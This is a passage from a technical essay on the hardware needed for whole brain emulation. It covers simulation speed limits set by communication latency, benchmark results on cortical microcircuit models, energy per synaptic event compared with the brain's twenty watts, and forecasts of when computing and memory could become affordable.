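2.5 × 10^15 / (1,000 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 360 seconds.

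Hard disks would be far slower, because the read head has to move for every spike. With 125 disks that each perform 100 separate reads a second, simulating one second of brain time would take 80 days.

Learning causes a further problem for solid-state drives, which wear out as they are rewritten. If every synaptic event changed a weight, the program would write each drive's full capacity once per second of brain time. A drive that tolerates 2,000 complete rewrites would last about half an hour of brain time.

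Drives are more useful for pausing an emulation. A machine could run one emulation in real time for two hours, save its state in six minutes, load another in six minutes and continue, losing 9 per cent of its time to swapping. Ten emulations sharing the machine would each average about an eleventh of real time, and none would occupy memory while paused. This would suit emulations that don't need constant contact with the outside world.

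### The latency ceiling

Processors must exchange spikes at least once per shortest synaptic delay, so an emulation's top speed, as a multiple of real time, is roughly that delay divided by the time one exchange takes. The middle column below uses the single-hop latency that Feng and colleagues measured on LineShine's network.

| Shortest delay | 1-microsecond exchange | 1.07 microseconds (LineShine, one hop) | 20-microsecond exchange |
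|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 100 times real time | 93 times | 5 times |
| 1 ms | 1,000 times | 930 times | 50 times |

These limits allow no time for calculation, and an exchange among tens of thousands of processors takes longer than one hop, so LineShine could not get close to the speeds in the middle column.

Adding processors shortens the calculation but not the exchange of data between them. With 78,000 LineShine processors, calculating 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity takes about 15 microseconds if memory bandwidth is the limit. A 20-microsecond exchange brings the total to 35 microseconds, so the emulation runs at 2.8 times real time. If the exchange took no longer on a larger machine, ten times as many processors would cut the total to about 21.5 microseconds, raising the speed by only about two-thirds, to 4.6 times real time.

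Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026) found in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* that current simulations spend more time waiting for the slowest processor than sending spikes between processors. Processors take slightly different times to simulate each interval, and all of them wait for the last one before exchanging spikes. If these times vary independently, exchanging spikes only once every D intervals should reduce the total wait by a factor of √D, because fast and slow intervals partly cancel out.

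Lober and colleagues tested this on a model with a shortest delay of 0.1 milliseconds within a brain area and 1 millisecond between areas. They gave each area its own compute node, so the nodes had to exchange spikes only once per millisecond. With D = 10, the formula predicts 68 per cent less waiting, but they measured 48 per cent less, because slow nodes tended to stay slow for thousands of intervals. For 128 areas with 130,000 neurons each, the real-time factor fell from 22.7 to 15.7.

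A human cortical area is too big for this arrangement. If the cortex has about 100 areas, each averages 160 million neurons. At 7,000 synapses per neuron and 25 bytes per synapse, one area would fill the memory of nearly 900 LineShine processors. Those processors would still have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds, and only the exchanges between areas could be less frequent.

Special hardware could increase the maximum speed of an emulation. *Communication Architecture Enabling 100x Accelerated Simulation of Biological Neural Networks* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2020) sets a target of simulating a billion neurons at 100 times real time, which leaves one microsecond to compute each 0.1-millisecond simulated step. The fastest axons carry a spike 6 millimetres in that step. If each node holds 1,000 neurons from one small patch of cortex, the spike has to pass through about 53 nodes.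 On an ordinary grid network, each hop would have to take less than 20 nanoseconds, which the team considered infeasible.

Their solution adds direct links between distant nodes, so a spike needs only two hops per step. The top speed is then slightly below the step length divided by twice the hop latency, or just under 500 times real time for 100-nanosecond hops. Calculation time and limited cable capacity reduce this to about 100 times. The team measured 140-nanosecond hops on existing boards, but the full design would need a million nodes, and a human brain would need 86 times as many.

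### A square millimetre of cortex

The usual speed test for spiking simulators is a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 300 million synapses. At first, one second of activity took several minutes to simulate. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the later results, which supply the table's rows up to 2023.

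| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 |
| 2018 | CPUs, 12 nodes | 2.5 |
| 2018 | One GPU | 1.8 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 1 |
| 2021 | One GPU | 0.7 |
| 2022 | CPUs, two nodes | 0.53 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, FPGA cluster | 0.25 |
| 2023 | One GPU | 0.27 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 |
| 2025 | Graphcore AI processors | 0.07 |
| 2026 | NeuroRing, two FPGAs | 0.83 |

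SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic (brain-inspired) machine with many small, low-power processor cores. Its designers planned for time steps of 1 millisecond, but this model needs 0.1 milliseconds. Better software made the same chips run 20 times faster within a year. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a specific task. Energy use per synaptic event also fell as these machines got faster.

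The record is still neuroAIx's factor of 0.05, or 20 times faster than real time. It is the fastest full-size entry in the PD14 model documentation's *Performance benchmarking*, which cites the 2026 version of the review. In *Accelerated cortical microcircuit simulations on massively distributed memory*, Schoefmann, Finkbeiner and Kunkel (2025) reached 15 times real time on processors that keep their memory beside their cores. They say less precise weights would allow more speed. In *NeuroRing*, Al Hafiz and Podobas (2026) did not beat the record, but ran faster than real time on only two FPGA cards.

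At these speeds, delays now matter more than arithmetic. Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, found that communication latency essentially set the speed limit for the IBM machine. On GPUs, the delay comes from launching routines. According to Senk and colleagues, one leading GPU program launches four routines per time step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The four launches take at least 10 microseconds per 0.1-millisecond step, so the program can't run much faster than ten times real time even if the calculations take no time.

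BrainScaleS, a system that gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, runs 10,000 times faster than real time. So far it can run only a reduced version of the model, because its wafer has 43 million synapse circuits, about a seventh of the number required.

The benchmark is easier than emulating the same piece of a real brain. The benchmark's synapses don't learn, and its wiring comes from statistics, so the IBM system could regenerate synapses instead of storing them. Senk and colleagues expect long-term learning to make simulations slower than these results suggest.

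### Why a whole brain is slower

At 25 bytes per synapse, the microcircuit takes up 7.5 gigabytes and fits on one GPU, so its spikes don't have to cross a network. A human brain with 10^14 synapses is 330,000 times larger and must be spread over thousands of processors.

The 32-GPU macaque simulation by Golosio and colleagues ran 15 times slower than real time, whereas in 2018 a single microcircuit ran only 1.8 times slower than real time on one GPU of the same type. The links between GPUs explain only some of this gap, because the macaque patches average 2.5 times as many synapses as the microcircuit and the two simulations used different software.

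The latency ceiling doesn't rule out emulating a whole brain in real time. Even if the shortest delay were 0.1 milliseconds, exchanges of 20 microseconds would leave 80 microseconds for calculation. But it is hard to keep exchanges that short among tens of thousands of processors without any falling behind.

### Hanson's million-fold emulations

Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the hardware cost of an emulation should rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that point, cost would rise faster than speed and approach infinity at a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed.

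Robin Hanson bases the million-fold figure on the slowness of neurons. In the "Scales" chapter of *The Age of Em*, he compares nerve signals, which travel at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, with signals on circuit boards, which travel at about half the speed of light. The circuit board signals are between one million and 300 million times faster. Neurons also take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. A program that needed 10,000 of these switching cycles to compute one firing would run about a million times faster than a brain.

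The signal-speed comparison assumes a machine no larger than a brain. At half the speed of light, a signal crosses a 50-metre machine hall in 0.33 microseconds. If neurons at opposite ends had a synaptic delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the emulation could run at no more than 300 times real time. In a machine 15 centimetres across, the limit would be 100,000 times. Arranging the emulated neurons as they are in the brain would help, because most connections that cross the whole machine would then have longer delays.

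Heat makes such a small machine hard to build. A brain uses about 20 watts, so an equally efficient computer running a million times faster would use 20 megawatts in little more than a litre. Spreading the parts out to cool them would lengthen the signal paths. Hanson accepts that energy and cooling could lower the highest speed at which cost stays proportional to speed. For existing supercomputers, the latency ceiling suggests a limit of tens or hundreds of times real time.

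*The Age of Em* also includes speeds down to a millionth of human speed in the range where cost is proportional to speed. That doesn't fit a slow emulation that stays in memory, because its memory cost per subjective hour rises as it slows. In his blog post, Hanson recognises the problem and expects very slow emulations to pay extra for storing a mental state. An emulation would avoid most of this extra cost by running in short bursts and staying on disk in between, provided each burst lasted much longer than the swap between disk and memory.

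### Bodies and surroundings

A simulated body and its surroundings have to run at the same speed as the brain. If the program updates the body once per simulated millisecond, running at 1,000 times real time leaves one microsecond to compute each update. Each update depends on the previous one, so latency sets the body's own maximum speed, and complicated surroundings could limit the emulation's speed before its neurons did.

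Physical bodies are harder to speed up. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second would give a thousand-fold emulation a new picture every 17 subjective seconds. Hanson points out that small bodies naturally move faster, and suggests a body about a millimetre tall for an emulation at that speed. Slow emulations have the opposite problem. The fastest human-scale model so far with both a cortex and a cerebellum runs 65 times slower than real time. At that speed, a person who normally reacts in 0.2 seconds would take 13 seconds, which is too slow to catch a ball or hold an ordinary conversation.

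Distance also becomes more noticeable at high speed. A thousand-fold emulation's 0.2-second reaction time lasts 0.2 milliseconds on an outside clock. Light in an optical fibre can travel only about 20 kilometres and back in that time, or 20 metres and back for an emulation running at a million times human speed. Hanson expects emulations that talk often to choose similar speeds, and those that deal with humans to run near human speed. He also notes that how long a project takes can depend on factors other than thinking speed. An emulated biologist at 1,000 times human speed would still have to wait for cells to grow.

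## Energy use compared with the brain's twenty watts

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, puts the glucose use of a young adult's brain at 77 milligrams a minute. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15,600 joules, so the brain's power is

0.077 × 15,600 / 60 ≈ 20 watts.

The human brain runs on about twenty watts. The most efficient digital hardware tested so far would need about five megawatts, roughly 240,000 times as much, to run a simple spiking model with the same number of synapses in real time.

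### Where the energy goes

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Thinking hard barely changes this. According to *The restless brain*, a change in brain activity often adds less than 5 per cent to the brain's resting energy use.

Cells first have to turn glucose into ATP. *Brain Temperature* estimates that ATP captures about 40 per cent of the energy and the rest becomes heat, which leaves about 8 of the brain's 20 watts for its cells to use.

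Only part of the brain's twenty watts powers spikes and the synaptic signals they trigger. Lennie estimates that these use 13 per cent of the energy in human cortex. Another 38 per cent keeps neurons and glia at their resting voltages, and most of the remainder goes to work unrelated to signalling, such as moving materials along axons.

Other budgets give signalling a much larger share than Lennie's does. An early budget for rat cortex, described in *Synapses*, assigned 47 per cent of energy to spikes, 34 per cent to currents in the receiving neurons and 13 per cent to resting voltages. It assumed an average of 4 spikes a second, 25 times Lennie's figure for humans, and extrapolated from squid axons, which waste more energy per spike than mammalian ones. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that sodium entry during a spike is only 25 per cent above the theoretical minimum, and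 that recycling transmitter packets may take more energy than the older budgets assumed. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* puts non-signalling work at a fifth of the total, compared with about half in Lennie's budget.

### Joules per synaptic event in the brain

Dividing the brain's power by its synaptic events per second gives an energy per event. With 10^14 synapses and one spike a second, this is

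20 / (10^14 × 1) = 2 × 10^-13 joules,

or 200 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). The plausible range of 10^13 to 10^16 events a second stretches the answer from 2,000 femtojoules down to 2. Senk and colleagues quote 19 to 760.

The figure of 200 femtojoules per event includes a share of the energy the brain uses for upkeep. If only 13 per cent of the brain's power depends on spikes, the figure falls to 26 femtojoules.

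By Lennie's figures, one spike in a human cortical neuron uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules and reaches 17,500 synapses, which is about 137,000 molecules per synapse. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* gives the energy of one ATP molecule as about 20 kT, where kT is the scale of thermal energy, 4.3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. Each spike therefore uses about 12 femtojoules of ATP energy per synapse, which takes about 30 femtojoules of glucose energy to produce.

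*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) instead uses glucose measurements and synapse counts, and finds that a synapse in primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules a second. This works out to 14 to 24 femtojoules per event at one spike a second, but 86 to 150 at Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes a second, so the firing rate is again the least certain input.

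### Measured energy on computers

The cortical microcircuit used for speed tests is also the standard energy test. Senk and colleagues define the energy per synaptic event as the electricity that a machine and its communication equipment draw at the wall socket while the network runs, divided by the number of synaptic events. Ten seconds of the model's activity produce about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events. When the NEST simulator ran on ordinary processors, power meters in the equipment racks took a reading about once a second. The definition leaves out the energy used to build the network and let its activity settle, which can be substantial in a short run.

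The last column of the table multiplies each result by 10^14 events a second, the low synapse count at one spike a second.

| Year | Hardware | Microjoules per event | Human scale, real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CPUs, 12 nodes | 9.9 | 990 MW |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 4.4 | 440 MW |
| 2018 | One GPU | 0.47 | 47 MW |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 0.60 | 60 MW |
| 2021 | One GPU | 0.25 | 25 MW |
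| 2022 | CPUs, one node | 0.33 | 33 MW |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, FPGA cluster | 0.28 | 28 MW |
| 2023 | One GPU | 0.074 | 7.4 MW |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 0.048 | 4.8 MW |
| 2025 | BrainScaleS, reduced model | 0.012 | 1.2 MW |

Faster runs generally used less energy, because a machine draws much of its power even when it is doing no useful work. SpiNNaker's new software, for example, cut the energy per event sevenfold on the same type of chip, even though the run used twice as many boards.

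The analogue circuits in BrainScaleS run at 10,000 times real time and can't slow down, so a human-scale version would draw about 12 gigawatts while running. It would also need over two million wafers.

The last column is probably too low for the other machines as well. A microcircuit neuron takes part in about ten times as many synaptic events per second as the average neuron in a brain with 10^14 synapses, so the energy for updating each neuron is divided among more events. Scaling neuroAIx by neurons instead of events gives about 50 megawatts. A large machine also uses energy for long-distance links and for processors waiting for others.

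The Digital Brain simulation by Lu and colleagues allows a rough check at full scale. If each of its 14,012 GPUs drew 300 watts, together they drew 4.2 megawatts. Each simulated second took 65 seconds to run, so it used about 270 megajoules. That is 0.8 microjoules per event, 17 times the neuroAIx figure. Emulating a brain in real time at that efficiency would take about 270 megawatts.

Comparing energy use by area avoids the need to count events in the brain. By Lennie's figures, the cortex uses 44 per cent of the brain's 20 watts and covers 190,000 square millimetres, so each square millimetre uses about 46 microwatts. The neuroAIx boards used 46 joules to simulate one second of activity in a square millimetre of cortex, about a million times as much energy as the brain uses. The simulated synapses were fixed, and there were far fewer of them than in human cortex.

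### Power from operation counts

A second way to estimate the power is to divide the FLOP/s a model needs by the FLOP/s a computer delivers per watt. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by their Linpack speed per watt, in 64-bit arithmetic. Günsch, in *Green500*, gives the top figure in November 2026 as 73.28 gigaFLOP/s per watt, for a French machine called KAIROS. It is a small system, and TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly as machines of the same design get larger. El Capitan, with 60.94 according to TOP500 (2026), is a better guide for a machine of the size an emulation needs. At a round 60, a model that takes 10^18 FLOP/s requires

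10^18 / (6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.7 × 10^7 watts,

or 17 megawatts.

Brain simulations run closer to HPCG speed than to Linpack speed, so the last column uses a hundredth of the Linpack speed at the same power. A processor may draw somewhat less power while it waits for data.

| Model | FLOP/s | At Linpack speed | At a hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, event-driven synapses | 5.3 × 10^15 | 88 kW | 9 MW |
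| Five compartments per neuron, event-driven synapses | 5 × 10^17 | 8 MW | 800 MW |
| Level 4, printed | 10^18 | 17 MW | 1.7 GW |
| Level 4, recalculated | 10^19 | 170 MW | 17 GW |
| Level 5, recalculated | 1.2 × 10^21 | 20 GW | 2 TW |
| Level 5, printed | 10^22 | 170 GW | 17 TW |
| Level 6 | 10^25 | 170 TW | 17,000 TW |

El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts on Linpack and LineShine draws 42, according to IT-Online. The largest AI data centres draw on the order of a gigawatt. Each of these amounts of power is more than enough for an event-driven spiking model, and a gigawatt might also be enough for the five-compartment model.

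By the recalculated estimate, a level 5 emulation would draw more power than all the AI chips now in use. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power deployed worldwide equals more than 15 million NVIDIA H100 chips (quoted in 翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). At 700 watts each, those would draw about 10 gigawatts. A level 6 emulation on current hardware would need more electricity than the whole world generates, which is about 3.5 terawatts on average.

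The power requirement depends heavily on the number format. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, about 24 times El Capitan's 64-bit figure. At that peak, meeting the recalculated level 5 estimate would take less than a gigawatt. A real program would fall far short of the peak, and some of the model's slower variables would need more than 16 bits.

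### Why the two estimates disagree

For an event-driven spiking model, the microcircuit results suggest a power draw of 5 to 50 megawatts, while an estimate based on the operation count at Linpack speed gives only 88 kilowatts. Most of the difference is energy used to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much.

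If all 5.3 × 10^15 operations were as cheap as that addition, they would take about 100 watts, only five times what the brain uses. But each synaptic event moves about 192 bytes between memory and processor. At 1.3 nanojoules for every 8 bytes, that comes to

192 / 8 × 1.3 ≈ 31 nanojoules,

which is close to the 48 nanojoules measured on neuroAIx and the 74 on the best GPU. For 10^14 events a second, moving the data would take about 3 megawatts. Linpack hides this because it reuses each number many times once it has fetched it. The HPCG column doesn't, and its 9 megawatts agrees with the measurements.

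Estimates based on a program that updates every synapse at every step are too high. Such a program performs about 2,000 times as many operations as the event-driven one, so even the Linpack column gives 170 megawatts. The roadmap's printed level 4 total of 17 megawatts falls inside the measured range by luck.

The brain, too, uses more energy for communication than for computation. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, divided the cortex's ATP use between the two and found that long-distance signalling took over 20 times as much as computation. A later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, put computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 3.5 watts. The split depends on their definition of computation, which differs from the one used in earlier energy budgets. Still, a synapse stores its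 strength where the signal arrives, so the brain doesn't have to fetch the weight from elsewhere.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the Landauer who estimated human memory) argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules.

Twenty watts therefore allows at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. The brain is far from this limit. A synaptic event uses 200 femtojoules, almost 70 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Levy and Calvert similarly find that a neuron's computation takes about 10^8 times the ideal energy.

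The limit applies to irreversible operations, those whose inputs can't be recovered from their outputs. It doesn't set a maximum on the FLOP needed to imitate a brain, because there is no fixed ratio between erased bits and floating-point operations. A protein might erase a single bit when it changes shape, yet predicting when it will change could take thousands of operations. Conversely, a spike involves a great many ion channels, which an integrate-and-fire model replaces with a few additions.

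If each operation discards one 32-bit number, Landauer's limit requires it to release at least 10^-19 joules at body temperature. The event-driven spiking model would then need at least half a milliwatt, so the limit allows it to use much less power than a brain. The minimum is about 110 watts for the recalculated level 5 model and a megawatt for level 6, so no improvement in ordinary chips could let them perform that many operations on 20 watts at that temperature. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle use less, but *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* considers it unlikely to work at the speeds conventional processors need.

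### How far efficiency could improve

Brain simulation already uses much less energy than it once did. *AHaH Computing* extrapolated from IBM's 2009 cat-scale run and estimated that simulating a human-scale cortex in real time would take over 7 gigawatts. That is about a thousand times today's best figures when they are scaled up to the same size.

Energy use in the table's single-GPU results fell by a factor of six between 2018 and 2023, halving about every two years. Getting from 7.4 megawatts to 20 watts would take between 18 and 19 more halvings, or roughly 35 years at the same pace.

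Efficiency may improve more slowly than this. Until about the 65-nanometre generation, power per unit of chip area stayed constant as transistors shrank, but Senk and colleagues note that this is no longer true. The most efficient supercomputer in November 2024 delivered 72.7 gigaFLOP/s per watt (TOP500, 2024), and the current leader, two years later, is less than 1 per cent better. This is partly because manufacturers have focused on AI chips, which mostly use fewer bits than the 64-bit arithmetic the list measures. But a spiking model depends more on memory traffic than on arithmetic in any format.

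Specialised hardware could save more energy by storing synapses beside the circuits that use them. SpiNNaker's successor should be about ten times as efficient as the original, and Senk and colleagues project that FPGA designs could reach about 10 nanojoules per event, or one megawatt for 10^14 events a second. That would be 50,000 times the brain's power but a small fraction of what one large data centre draws, so running a spiking emulation at human scale doesn't require hardware as efficient as the brain.

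## Forecasting dates from the price of computing

Four numbers are enough to estimate when a project could afford an emulation's hardware. They are the speed the model needs in FLOP/s (C), the budget in dollars (B), the speed one dollar buys in some starting year (P), and the number of years in which that speed per dollar grows tenfold (D). Forecasters call speed per dollar price-performance. The estimate is

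year = starting year + D × log10(C / (B × P)).

B × P is the speed the budget would buy at the start, so the logarithm is the number of tenfold improvements still needed. The same formula works for memory, with bytes in place of FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom put ordinary computers at 2.33 × 10^6 FLOP/s per dollar in 2007, growing tenfold every 6.36 years. For their printed level 4 figure of 10^18 FLOP/s and a budget of $1 million, the date is

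2007 + 6.36 × log10(10^18 / (10^6 × 2.33 × 10^6)) ≈ 2007 + 36 = 2043,

or 2042 in their table, which rounds down.

A tenfold error in C, B or P moves the date by D years, here about six. These errors add up. For example, choosing a program that updates every synapse instead of an event-driven one raises C almost 2,000 times and delays the date by 21 years. An error in D is worse because it multiplies the whole wait. A tenfold error, which would turn 36 years into 360, is unlikely, but two historical price-performance trends that Epoch AI lists take 7.7 and 14.7 years per tenfold gain. Those rates give dates of 2050 and 2090, respectively.

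Running the emulation ten times slower than real time has the same effect as a tenfold larger budget for arithmetic, but it does not reduce the memory needed.

### The roadmap's dates

Sandberg and Bostrom base their processing forecasts on two trends in price-performance, which grows tenfold every 6.4 years on the commodity trend and every 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend. For memory, they used 4.8 years. The table gives their dates for $1 million. It also gives dates for $1 billion, calculated as they instruct by subtracting 19.1 years on the commodity trend and 11.1 years on the supercomputer trend.

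| Level | FLOP/s, printed | Commodity, $1 million | Supercomputer, $1 million | Commodity, $1 billion | Supercomputer, $1 billion | Memory, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2023 | 2008 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2049 | 2022 | 2019 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2068 | 2033 | 2029 |

One of these dates was already wrong when the roadmap came out. On the supercomputer trend, a billion dollars should have bought 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2008. The fastest machine that year, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, cost about $100 million. It reached 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s according to a footnote in the roadmap, or 1.026 × 10^15 according to its Appendix B. A billion dollars would therefore have bought about ten Roadrunners, with 1 to 2% of the predicted speed in total.

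The supercomputer dates in the main table are too early because they use the wrong baseline. Appendix B correctly divides Roadrunner's speed by its price to get 10.26 million FLOP/s per dollar, but the dates fit only if a dollar bought 100 times as much. If 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s cost $1 million in 2008, the formula reproduces every date from level 4 to level 10, rounded down. Most likely someone entered the project's budget of $1 million instead of the machine's price. At 3.7 years per tenfold improvement, this hundredfold error makes the dates 7.4 years too early, so level 4 should read 2026 and level 5 should read 2041.

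The growth rate was also too optimistic. El Capitan cost about $600 million and reaches 1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack, or 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar. Even from the corrected baseline, the supercomputer trend predicted roughly a hundred times more by the end of 2024. Between Roadrunner and El Capitan, price-performance grew tenfold every 6.6 years.

Sandberg and Bostrom got the figure of 3.7 years from the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, which lists speeds, not prices. They noticed that the machines were gaining speed partly by adding processors. Extra processors cost money, so the trend mixed cheaper computing with bigger purchases. Growth in total speed has since slowed. LineShine's Linpack result is 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak according to TOP500 (2026). This result is 2,100 times Roadrunner's from 18 years earlier, a tenfold gain every 5.4 years.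 At the old rate, the leader would now be about 34 times faster. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), the November list has only 27 new systems, the fewest ever.

The forecast from the commodity trend was much more accurate. It predicted that a billion dollars would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2023, and exascale machines costing about $600 million arrived in the early 2020s.

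### The forecast with current prices

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 "bit-operations" per second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each). Dividing by 16 gives about 8.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly 30 times El Capitan's 64-bit figure. This conversion is approximate because some chips gain extra speed in their narrowest formats.

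Since 2023 this measure has grown by about 49 per cent a year, or tenfold every 5.8 years. Epoch's 90 per cent interval corresponds to a tenfold increase every 4.5 to 7.5 years. Growth comes in jumps. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Most of the gain comes from new designs, since the prices of old ones fall little. An H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and still cost $26,000 in 2025.

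The next table repeats the forecast from both starting points. The 64-bit columns begin with El Capitan in November 2024 and use 6.6 years per tenfold gain, without adjusting for inflation. The 16-bit columns begin with Epoch's figure for the end of 2025 and use 5.8 years.

| Model | FLOP/s | 64-bit, $1 million | 64-bit, $1 billion | 16-bit, $1 million | 16-bit, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
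| Spiking, event-driven synapses | 5.3 × 10^15 | 2026 | Already | Already | Already |
| Level 4, printed | 10^18 | 2041 | Already | 2032 | Already |
| Level 4, recalculated | 10^19 | 2048 | 2028 | 2037 | Already |
| Level 5, recalculated | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2061 | 2042 | 2049 | 2032 |
| Level 5, printed | 10^22 | 2067 | 2048 | 2055 | 2037 |
| Level 6 | 10^25 | 2087 | 2067 | 2072 | 2055 |

Using the roadmap's printed requirements, the dates when $1 million would buy enough 64-bit computing are within a year of those in its commodity column. Eighteen years of new data have barely changed that forecast. The 16-bit dates are 9 to 15 years earlier, so the choice of number format now shifts the forecast about as much as changing the model's computing requirement by a factor of 10 to 100.

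All these dates are too early for a real program. The 64-bit columns use Linpack speed and the 16-bit columns use peak speed, whereas large brain simulations have sustained around 1 per cent of peak. Allowing for that adds a factor of 100, which delays the dates by 12 to 13 years. Epoch's prices also cover only the chip and its card or module, not the rest of the server, the network or the building.

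### Memory has become more expensive

Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 8 petabytes of working memory by 2019, or a gigabyte for about 12 cents. Their rate of 4.8 years per tenfold gain implies that a gigabyte cost between $25 and $30 in 2008. In October 2026, a basic 8-gigabit chip, which holds one gigabyte, cost $27.50 (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*).

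Much of this is recent. TechSpot reports that memory prices are back at 2007 levels and cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that they have risen more than 400 per cent since the start of 2024. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue from DRAM, the standard type of working memory, rose 369 per cent in a year while shipments grew by about 4 per cent. But the fall in prices had slowed long before. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* found that prices fell tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, but after 2010 the rate was only about tenfold every 14 years. The slowdown also appears in the John McCallum price series that Sandberg and Bostrom used.

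At $27.50 a gigabyte, the roadmap's 8 petabytes of memory would cost $220 million, and the event-driven model's 2.5 petabytes would cost $69 million. The chips to do the event-driven model's arithmetic at peak 16-bit speed would cost about $60,000. Memory prices must fall by a factor of 69 before that model's memory fits a $1 million budget. That would happen around 2035 at the roadmap's rate and around 2052 at the rate since 2010. A return to early 2024 prices would make the 2052 date about ten years earlier.

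Fast memory beside the processor could cost slightly less than this or up to 60 per cent more. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest kind used in AI chips. This equals $24 to $44 per gigabyte, or $60 million to $110 million for the model. A project that bought finished GPUs would pay far more, because the price would include processing power it could not use. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2.5 petabytes would require 31,000 of them, which would cost about $810 million at the 2025 price.

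Memory prices are unlikely to fall soon. The market researcher TrendForce expects smaller increases through 2027 but no decline. Each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and Rojas cites a Deloitte forecast that no substantial new capacity will open before 2029 or 2030.

### Sandberg's simulated futures

A single forecast date does not show the uncertainty in its inputs. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drew the inputs at random 100,000 times and counted the resulting dates. Each run used a level of detail, centred on electrophysiology with a spread of about one level, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. The processing requirement for each level came from the roadmap. For price-performance, Sandberg fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then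 levels off, to a random resample of historical data.

The forecast assumed that emulation would arrive once hardware, scanning, and the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a model were all ready. Serious work on scanning would begin at a random time within 30 years and take about ten more years, give or take ten. Work on the neuroscience would begin at the same time, but its duration varied much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

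Half of the simulated futures that produced a whole brain emulation did so by 2064. The middle half of the arrival dates ran from 2053 to 2080, and only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. In a fifth of all the simulated futures, computing levelled off before it was good enough for emulation.

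The choice of price data and curve had a large effect.

| Fit to past prices | Median date | Middle half of dates |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 |
| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 |
| Plain exponential | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 |

The plain exponential gives the latest dates because it follows the slower long-run trend, while the S-curves follow the faster growth after 2000. With Nordhaus's data, hardware never became good enough in 51 per cent of futures. In the futures where an emulation did arrive, neuroscience was usually the last condition met. So the model doesn't show whether hardware or neuroscience will come last.

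Some of the S-curves are also physically impossible. The top of Sandberg's 90 per cent range for 2100 is 3 × 10^46 million instructions a second per dollar. He cites a physical limit of about 10^50 bits a second for a kilogram of matter, so one dollar would have to buy 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit.

Sandberg left memory out of his forecast because he thought it "very likely" that storage would be ready many years before processing. At current prices, however, processing for a spiking model with event-driven synapses would become affordable before storage. He describes the forecast as in many ways a combination of his own guesses.

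### Whether hardware or data sets the date

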